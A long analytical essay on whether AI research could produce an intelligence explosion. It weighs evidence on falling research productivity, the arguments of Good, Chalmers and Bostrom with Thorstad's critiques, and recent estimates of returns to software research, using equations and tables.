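In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an economist commenting on an early version of the paper accepted that research was getting harder in percentage terms but asked why percentages should be the standard. The choice matters greatly for chips. The number of transistors that the industry added to a chip each year rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the yearly gain per researcher, counted in transistors, rose more than 150,000-fold. Someone who measures progress in transistors could therefore say that ideas got much easier to find.

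Bloom and colleagues used percentages because the growth models they were testing assume that a fixed research effort produces a constant percentage growth rate. Percentages are also the fair test of the singularity hypothesis, since its advocates extrapolate a doubling time. Across the whole economy, the absolute gain per researcher has fallen too, because American productivity is only a few times higher than in the 1930s, far too small a rise to make up for 23 times the research effort.

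Critics also question whether total factor productivity measures ideas at all. Samuel Hammond notes in a think-tank essay, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (FAI, 2023), that it is a residual, which mixes new technology with better institutions and anything else that makes labour and capital more effective. This seems right, and it is a good reason to put more weight on the product studies, which count physical things such as transistors and bushels.

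*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge. It splits the path from research to growth into two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth, and uses patents to stand for ideas. It follows the patenting of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and there was no systematic decline in patenting after allowing for research inputs. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and that link stayed fairly steady. The growth left over after accounting for patents declined. On this reading, research works about as well as it did in the 1980s, and the slowdown came from something else.

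The obvious weakness is the reliance on patents. If firms now file three patents on an invention that would once have earned one, patents per researcher will rise even while inventions per researcher fall. The 2025 version of the paper partly addresses this by finding little evidence of a decline in high-quality patenting common to all firms. Still, the product studies by Bloom and colleagues provide evidence against its argument that doesn't depend on patents or on deciding what counts as an idea. They show that the same doubling of transistors came to require eighteen times the research effort. A failure to turn ideas into sales can't explain that increase, because the chips were made and sold.

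Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion using Census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They found that a given percentage increase in a firm's research raised its output by more than it used to. But its rivals' research had also become more effective, so each innovation lost its value sooner. A firm can then earn an excellent return on research that adds little to the economy, much as an advertising campaign can pay for itself by taking customers from a competitor. This result is compatible with the aggregate figures of Bloom and colleagues, but gives a different reason for them.

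An unlimited number of AI researchers would remedy a shortage of ideas, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, but they would help much less if these critics are right about the economy as a whole and the problem arises after ideas are found. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. An intelligence explosion needs better machines, though, and machines can design their successors without selling well, as long as someone keeps funding them. The dispute therefore matters more for forecasts of economic growth than for Good's argument.

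### What this means for an explosion

Thorstad counts falling research productivity among his five reasons for doubting the singularity hypothesis. It is a very good reason to doubt simple extrapolations of Moore's law, because sustaining the trend takes growing research effort, and the number of people and the share of income that goes to research can't rise forever.

The historical cases are weaker evidence against Good's argument, because in all of them the technology under study contributed little to the growth in research effort. Better corn, for example, didn't produce more corn breeders. Research effort grew because budgets grew and more people went to university. In Good's loop the machines are the researchers, so research effort (*L*) rises with the level of technology (*A*).

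Take the simplest version, in which research effort is proportional to the level of technology. Putting *L* = *sA* into the Jones equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,s^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This is the general growth equation with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is faster than exponential when *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, when *r* is above 1.

Growth can speed up even while research productivity keeps falling. Suppose *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5. Each time technology doubles, research productivity drops by 29%, but the number of researchers doubles, so the growth rate rises by 41%. With *β* = 3, close to the estimate for the whole economy, a doubling of technology cuts research productivity to an eighth, so even with twice as many researchers, growth slows to a quarter of its former rate. The value of *r* for AI research has to be measured separately and can't be inferred from the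 5 for chips or the 0.32 for the economy. It might also change after it is measured. When the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that a growing AI workforce could outrun the decline in research productivity, Hammond answered that the return would probably shrink towards zero as the workforce grew.

Research effort may also grow proportionally less than technology, for instance because people still do part of the work. If a 1% improvement in technology adds only *γ*% to research effort, the condition becomes *r* > 1/*γ*, so with *γ* = 0.5, *r* must exceed 2. The required *r* grows without limit as *γ* approaches 0, and at *γ* = 0 no value is high enough. Corn is an example of *γ* = 0, the only case in which falling research productivity by itself rules out acceleration.

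## The arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom for an explosion

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion once machines do the research, but that doesn't mean there will be one. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and he treated it as obvious that an explosion would follow. He didn't estimate how much better the new machine would be or how long the work would take. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel note in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the think tank IEET, that Good was thinking more about how an explosion would begin than about how far it would go. Two philosophers, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have since tried to supply what Good left out.

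### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is short:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
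3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and every premise holds only "absent defeaters", an important condition. His argument is much more cautious than most writing about the singularity. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

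Chalmers has two arguments that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman found a weakness in the argument from evolution. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that it had evolved there, so its appearance on Earth may be weak evidence of how hard it is to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly for this reason.

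The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks emulations could still help find an extendible method, for example by running faster than people. Ordinary programming and machine learning look extendible, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

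Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by induction for the step from AI+ to AI++. Let *δ* be the amount by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator. If every system can create another that exceeds it by at least *δ*, a long enough series will reach AI++. If the gain is measured as a ratio instead, and each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations and a thousandfold rise takes 73.

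A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of interest in building successors, and deliberate prevention. He considers the last two, which concern motives, the most likely. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government wouldn't prevent AI+, because another country might then get there first. The category of defeaters is so wide that it can include a shortage of chips or energy, so someone who expects such a shortage could accept the whole argument and still not expect an explosion. Chalmers acknowledges that the line between lacking the resources and lacking the ability is blurry.

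### How far design ability has to keep up

The induction rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a designer that is 10% more intelligent can always design systems that are at least 10% more intelligent. He thinks it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if the returns diminish, or if intelligence has little to do with design ability.

A simple model shows how closely the thesis has to hold. Set human intelligence at 1 and suppose that the best machine each generation can design has intelligence

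$$I_{n+1} = m\,I_n^{\,q}$$

Here *m* is the size of the first step, so *m* = 1.1 means people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. The exponent *q* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the best design improves when its designer becomes 1% more intelligent. The proportionality thesis amounts to *q* ≥ 1. If *q* is below 1, each step is smaller than the last, and intelligence approaches a ceiling of *m*<sup>1/(1−*q*)</sup>.

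| *q* | Total rise if the first step is 10% | Total rise if the first step is a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.9 | 2.6-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.95 | 6.7-fold | about a million-fold |
| 0.99 | about 14,000-fold | about 10<sup>30</sup>-fold |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

An explosion therefore doesn't strictly require the proportionality thesis, but it requires something close to it, and how close depends on the size of the first step. For a thousandfold rise, *q* must be above 0.986 if the first step is only a 10% improvement on human intelligence, but 0.9 is enough if the first step is a doubling. Chalmers makes a similar point informally when he says that the thesis need only hold for one type of system and for a limited number of generations.

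As evidence that it holds at all, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. One of Thorstad's two objections is that the example comes from the very start of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy ideas. A sceptic can agree that returns were excellent in Turing's day and still expect them to fall over a long series of improvements.

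Thorstad's other objection is that the example switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the argument entirely in terms of design ability, but then the example would need Turing's machines to be good designers, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. It also isn't clear that Turing's advantage as a designer was small. Both objections seem to me to defeat the example, which leaves the thesis unsupported but doesn't refute it.

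In his 2012 reply, Chalmers said that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every improvement to be at least *δ*. This answers the formal objection, but McDermott could still ask why the next improvement of that size should be possible, and Chalmers agrees that this question is open.

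Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we train a superteacher who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, since a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what anyone can learn. AI is importantly different because its designers can change the machine itself, but the parody shows that Good's form of reasoning also needs evidence about how much each improvement in ability improves the next generation.

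### Thinking faster and thinking better

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a different route to runaway growth in 1985, and Yudkowsky summarized it in 1996. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and human-level AI takes over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

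He also combines the two, in an example where each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. Nearly all the gain is in speed. After ten generations, a day and a half before the four years are up, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. A thousandfold rise in intelligence would take 73 generations, and the machines would have to design the last one in about a hundredth of a trillionth of a second. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the series before then. Even if it allowed a millionfold gain in speed, intelligence would have risen less than sevenfold when the machines reached that limit, and later generations would take however long the fastest possible hardware needed to design them.

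A speed explosion, in which computers keep getting faster, could happen without anyone observing an intelligence explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of simulated people running on such computers. If the people and their surroundings speed up together, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders see the simulation get faster until they can no longer follow it, and by then it may look like noise to them.

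The result changes if only one side speeds up. A mind that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions, up to the limit set by the available information. Using the extra computing power to simulate more people, rather than faster ones, doesn't make any of them more intelligent, although a larger society may invent things sooner. Hutter also finds an explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, which is a weakness because a loop through software alone would have to produce an explosion with fixed computing power.

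Chalmers replied that a perfectly uniform speed-up is unlikely and that the simulated people would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with. He also thinks speed matters more than Hutter's example suggests. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, would think about 160 million times as fast as each of them, even before allowing for their number. Chalmers compares its advantage over us to our advantage over a dog. Vinge doubted that a fast dog would ever have a human insight, but the two views are compatible, since speed helps most when the mind can already solve the problem given enough time.

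In *Hutter on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that Hutter is unsure whether minds can be much more intelligent than ours, as opposed to faster, but is sure that there is a lot of room for improvement overall. Much of the practical case for an explosion therefore holds even if intelligence in the narrow sense can't rise far above the human level. The claim that the results would be beyond human understanding would then fail, because people could replay a recording in slow motion and follow it.

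### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces Chalmers's series of generations with a continuous rate:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An explosion happens if optimization power rises while recalcitrance stays low or falls.

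In his worked example, people supply a constant effort *c* and the system adds effort equal to its own intelligence *I*. He takes recalcitrance to be inversely proportional to *I*, so that improvements get easier as the system becomes more intelligent. With a constant *k* for the general pace, this gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,(c + I)\,I$$

Before the system contributes anything, effort is just *c*, and intelligence grows exponentially at the rate *kc*. Bostrom assumes that it doubles every 18 months in this phase, so *kc* = ln 2 / 18 per month. Now start the clock when the system contributes as much as its human designers, that is, at *I* = *c*. The solution is

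$$I(t) = \frac{c}{2^{\,1 - t/18} - 1}$$

with *t* in months. Intelligence doubles in about 7.5 months and has risen tenfold after 15.5. It reaches a thousand times its starting level less than a day before the end of month 18, when the denominator becomes zero and the formula reaches infinity.

Nearly all of this depends on falling recalcitrance. The next table keeps the same starting point and changes only what happens to recalcitrance afterwards.

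| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| rises in proportion | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

An observer who saw only the first doubling would have trouble telling these cases apart, since measurements of intelligence are nowhere near precise enough.

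Bostrom's main quantitative reason for expecting recalcitrance to fall comes from history. If the capacity of computer systems doubled every 18 months while people put in a roughly constant effort, each unit of capacity must have become easier to add. Thorstad replies that research effort wasn't constant, since it rose eighteenfold in the chip industry, and that doubling hardware capacity doesn't double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's model, with the facts corrected, wouldn't produce even exponential growth.

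The correction to how intelligence is measured matters more than the correction to research effort. If we measure intelligence in transistors and correct only the research effort, recalcitrance still falls, because the industry adds far more transistors per researcher than it did in 1971. With the values fitted to the chip data earlier (*λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.19), the time until intelligence becomes infinite increases from 18 months to about 23. If effort was instead constant but intelligence rises only with the logarithm of hardware capacity, recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential. Thorstad's result requires both corrections, so his objection is only as strong as his claim about how intelligence relates to hardware.

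Bostrom also offers several less mathematical reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly simplify the first brain emulation, train a system on far more text, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but thinks Bostrom infers too much from them, because early improvements to a new technology often come quickly and then slow down. On the larger store of text, he points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that its benefits to us have been limited. No single person has read it, though, so this reply is weaker than it seems. Bostrom also suggests that one software insight could be enough, or that a system could reach a level of general reasoning at which it becomes good at improving itself. Thorstad says these last two suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it, and I think that is fair.

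### Compute, performance and the units of intelligence

For the claim that intelligence lags behind hardware, Thorstad relies on Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. In each, an exponential increase in computing power brought only a linear improvement:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
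|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point measure of fit to the real molecule |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | a third of a degree |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points in the drilling success rate |

Variation in computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019, during which the programs' computing power rose by a factor of about 10<sup>8</sup>.

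Thorstad adds a reductio against the view that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so the view implies that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He invites advocates of the singularity hypothesis to name a performance measure that has grown exponentially.

When computing power grows exponentially, chess programs improve linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their scoring odds against a fixed opponent. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a fixed gap in points always stands for the same expected result between two players. With a gap of 242 points, the stronger player should score about four points for every one the weaker player scores, counting a draw as half a point each. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points to a program's rating and so multiplies its odds by about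 four, while a thousand times the computing power multiplies them by about 65. If computing power doubles every two years, the odds double about every 3.3 years.

The other results are still real. A degree of temperature isn't a logarithmic unit, and better weather forecasts do take exponentially more computing. But several of the scales have a maximum, so performance on them must level off however capable the system becomes. A drilling success rate can't rise by 43 percentage points three times, and the protein measure can't exceed 100.

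The study also provides less evidence about better algorithms than about more computing. Thompson and colleagues mention that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop processor, three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. Computing power and algorithms improved together for sixty years, so a comparison over time may attribute to hardware some of the gains that came from better algorithms. An AI system that does AI research would presumably improve both computing power and algorithms.

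#### What depends on the scale

Exponential growth in *I* is only linear growth in log *I*, and since intelligence has no natural unit, neither *I* nor log *I* is the true measure. IQ doesn't supply a unit, because it places people relative to a population, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Chalmers accepts that any measure on which his argument works can probably be rescaled into one on which it fails, and he restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitions. But our intuitions are mostly about who is more intelligent than whom, and few people have any idea what "twice as intelligent as Einstein" would mean.

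Whether intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date can depend on the scale used to measure it. Switching to logarithms preserves such a date, but Hutter uses chess to show that another change of scale can create one. Chess has a perfect strategy, so perfect play can count as *I* = 1. If a program's intelligence at time *t* equals *t*, it improves steadily and reaches perfection at *t* = 1, with no explosion. Measured by 1/(1 − *I*), the same program scores 10 when *t* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *t* is 0.999, and its score becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess, but he adds that a tiny lead near the top of a bounded scale could still decide which of two competitors survives.

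His own preferred measure of general intelligence is bounded in this way. It scores any agent between 0 and 1 by its expected performance across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Intelligence can't rise infinitely on this measure, but an explosion in the ordinary sense might still be possible, depending on how far below the top humans are, which nobody knows.

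Some facts don't depend on which scale we use to measure intelligence, as long as every scale ranks systems in the same order. These include which of two systems does better on a given task, and the date on which a machine first beats the world champion or finishes in a week a project that takes a human team a year. We can therefore check whether the gaps between such events are shrinking without choosing a scale. The speed of research doesn't depend on a scale for intelligence either. If AI doubles the rate at which engineers reduce the computing power needed for a fixed task, that rate has doubled however we measure the AI's intelligence. Claims about a feedback loop are much easier to test when they concern quantities like these.

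### Whether intelligence is one quantity

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which is why many psychologists believe in general intelligence. The pattern may not hold for machines, and some critics doubt that it reflects a single ability even in people. Thorstad accepts the concept for the sake of argument because he thinks the growth claims fail anyway.

Chalmers tries to make the argument without relying on a general notion of intelligence. He needs a self-amplifying capacity, *G*, such that systems with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more *G*. He also needs a capacity we care about, *H*, that rises when *G* rises far enough. *G* could be programming ability, and *H* could be a kind of scientific reasoning. An explosion then requires that *G* amplifies itself, that *G* and *H* are correlated, and that there are no defeaters.

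This version avoids disputes about the word "intelligence", but the correlation has to be shown separately for every *H*. Machines that are excellent at writing software might be no better than we are at making peace. Chalmers replies that they might design systems that are good at it. That may be so, but designing a good peacemaker seems to require a way to tell whether it has succeeded, which programming skill alone doesn't provide.

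The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans, and so will distort what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least track something people care about, so an explosion in that quality would still be enormously important. This seems a sufficient reply to Dennett, but it doesn't show that an increase in whatever people care about would lead to further increases.

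### Yudkowsky's question about reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) avoids defining intelligence as far as possible. People could point at burning sticks and ask why fire is hot long before they knew what fire was, and he thinks we can ask about intelligence in the same way. He asks how much further a system improves when it reinvests its gains in improving itself.

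He borrows a number from nuclear physics to mark out the possible answers. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In the first working reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction took two minutes to double only because a small share of the neutrons arrived with a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The comparison is only an illustration, but it shows that the time each round takes can matter as much as the return.

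Yudkowsky's three scenarios correspond to values of *k*:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so reinvestment soon stops paying. A million von Neumanns would achieve little more than one.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI behaves like the world economy, which has long reinvested its gains and grown roughly exponentially. AI contributes gradually, and growth speeds up without a sudden break.
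- **Explosion (*k* far above 1).** An AI system can improve its own algorithms and get more hardware, which no human society could do with its brains, so its growth leaves the old trend behind.

The argument for a fizzle is that *w* units of work produce log *w* units of improvement, which the system adds to its work. With a million units of work and base-10 logarithms, the first round gains 6 units. The second round gains log 1,000,006, or about 6.000003, so reinvesting the first gain adds almost nothing.

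But this adds performance to work as if they were measured in the same units. If each extra unit of performance made the system ten times as productive at research, six units would multiply its work a millionfold, and the logarithm would cancel out. Data on how compute affects performance aren't enough, because we also need to know how performance affects research.

Yudkowsky supports the explosion scenario with an argument from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains didn't require exponentially more evolution. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified, and it is weak evidence about engineering. It counts against the idea that minds always get exponentially harder to improve, but it doesn't show the effect of reinvestment, because natural selection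 didn't use the brains it had produced to design the next ones. More usefully, he proposes that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with advocates of the singularity hypothesis. He holds that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before we look at the evidence, need extraordinary evidence. In his view, sustained growth by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate is such a claim, so advocates need to do more than show that this growth is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations.

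Chalmers says that opponents should identify which step fails and whether it fails because of weak self-amplification, a missing correlation or a particular defeater, while proponents should show that none of these obstacles will stop the process. He also argues that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think about it, but this is not evidence that one will happen.

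Thorstad's rule is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as extraordinary. A thousandfold rise in intelligence can follow from fairly ordinary assumptions, even though it sounds extraordinary. The Jones equation gives faster-than-exponential growth whenever research effort rises in proportion to technology and *r* is above 1. People who find those assumptions plausible won't start from a low probability, but people who look at how past growth spurts ended will, and neither starting point is obviously neutral.

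The evidence required should also depend on how fast the explosion is supposed to be. Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce the same result anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, which gives 90 points in three centuries and falls far short of AI++. Still, as Hanson noticed, the argument claims little speed. On a scale where AI++ means a thousandfold rise, reaching it in thirty years takes one doubling every three years, which is slower than the past growth in transistor counts. Bostrom thinks it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and a few years. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is hard to resist at the fast end of that range, but Chalmers could defend his weaker claim with much less evidence.

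## When AI that improves AI would speed itself up

Most recent work on the feedback loop tracks algorithmic efficiency instead of intelligence. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a training run that took 3,000 chips last year takes 1,000 of the same chips this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

The fastest version of the loop needs no new hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suppose that AI systems can do every part of AI research and that the supply of chips stops growing as soon as those systems arrive. All further progress then has to come from software, by which they mean algorithms, training data and better ways of using a finished model. If progress still kept accelerating, they would call it a software intelligence explosion.

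### The condition for fully automated research

The loop has three steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable or reduce the computing power it needs. The same chips can then supply more research effort, because they run more copies of the AI, or faster or smarter ones. The extra effort leads to the next better algorithm.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with automated researchers that write papers. At first the chips can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues but slows down. Now suppose the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead. They last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued,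 infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the work per doubling rises by less than a factor of two and slows down if it rises by more.

The returns to research, *r*, express the same thing in general form. If *S* is the level of software, each doubling of *S* takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, and so 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the doubling before. The workforce, meanwhile, is twice as large. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

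$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

This is below 1, meaning that progress speeds up, if and only if *r* is above 1. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together would take about nine times as long as the first. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time for all doublings |
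|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

At *r* = 0.8, a thousandfold rise in about two years would be extraordinary by historical standards, even though progress would be slowing throughout. The two cases differ much more over the next thousandfold rise, which would take another two months at *r* = 1.2 and more than eleven years at *r* = 0.8.

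All this assumes that doubling the software doubles the research workforce. Eth and Davidson make that true by definition, by counting software as doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. But nobody records software progress in these units. The available data mostly show how much less computing it takes to train a system to a given standard, so using the definition requires converting one measure into the other.

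### How large *r* is for software

Until machines do the research, *r* can be estimated only from human research, by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort grow. The most relevant data come from Epoch AI and cover computer vision. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure effort, Epoch counted the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning (the training of large neural networks). The central estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

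Eth and Davidson set this beside estimates from other fields:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training compute | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), training data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row is very rough. It divides the median improvement of many standard algorithms on large problems, 28% a year, by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Only the first two rows concern deep learning, and the second measures how much data a system needs to learn, not how much computing it needs.

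These figures leave out two sources of progress. Developers can improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or letting it use tools, and a more efficient training method can produce a more capable model as well as a cheaper one. Eth and Davidson think each could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, which gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. They halve this range to 0.5 to 2 because computing power grew throughout the period behind the data but would stay fixed in their scenario. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays fixed and society doesn't intervene.

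That seems as confident as the evidence allows, and perhaps slightly too confident. The range for computer vision includes values below 1, and it doesn't account for the chance that author counts are a poor measure of effort. The true *r* is lower if companies hired many researchers who published nothing, because effort then grew faster than the count, and higher if newcomers were on average less able than the people already in the field. The vision data also measure the compute needed to train AI, whereas the loop depends on AI getting better or taking less compute to run. This difference may matter little, since OpenAI found that the two kinds of efficiency improved at almost the same rate in image recognition, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

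In a later paper, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Running estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to find easy gains on | 1.7 |
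| Returns get worse before full automation arrives, by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the starting one only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. Each correction rests on thin evidence. The first doubles *r*, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without it, the final estimate would be 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the true value is above or below 1.

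*r* has to fall to zero eventually, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much, however good the software. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above the human level. They point out that leading AI systems use far more computing to learn than a human brain does by usual estimates, so there seems to be a lot of room for improvement.

### How fast and how far it might go

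Davidson and Houlden simulated what would follow full automation. They split research input into thinking, *L*, and computing for experiments, *C*:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,\bigl(L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha}\bigr)^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad L \propto S$$

This is the Jones equation with computing added. Thinking grows with the software, computing stays fixed, and *a* sets the pace. The exponent *α* is the importance of thinking relative to computing. Their central value is 0.5, so twice as much thinking raises research input by only 41%. The central value of *λ*, which allows for duplicated work, is 0.6. Each doubling now takes

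$$2^{\,\alpha\lambda\,(1/r-1)}$$

times as long as the last, with *r* = *αλ*/*β*. The threshold is still *r* = 1, and the simpler formula is the case *αλ* = 1. With their central value, *αλ* = 0.3, the pace changes much more gently in both directions. At *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and at *r* = 0.8 it takes 1.05 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold rise takes 8.6 months in one case and 12.8 in the other.

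The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| *αλ* | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> times | 10<sup>11</sup> times |

The estimate of the immediate speed-up assumes that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able ones, all thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but most of it is wasted when experiments have to share the same chips and many copies work in parallel. The central values of *α* and *λ* imply a 15-fold speed-up. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply a 10-fold speed-up for software when they estimated the total directly, and 28-fold when they estimated each source of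 gain separately. Davidson and Houlden chose 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

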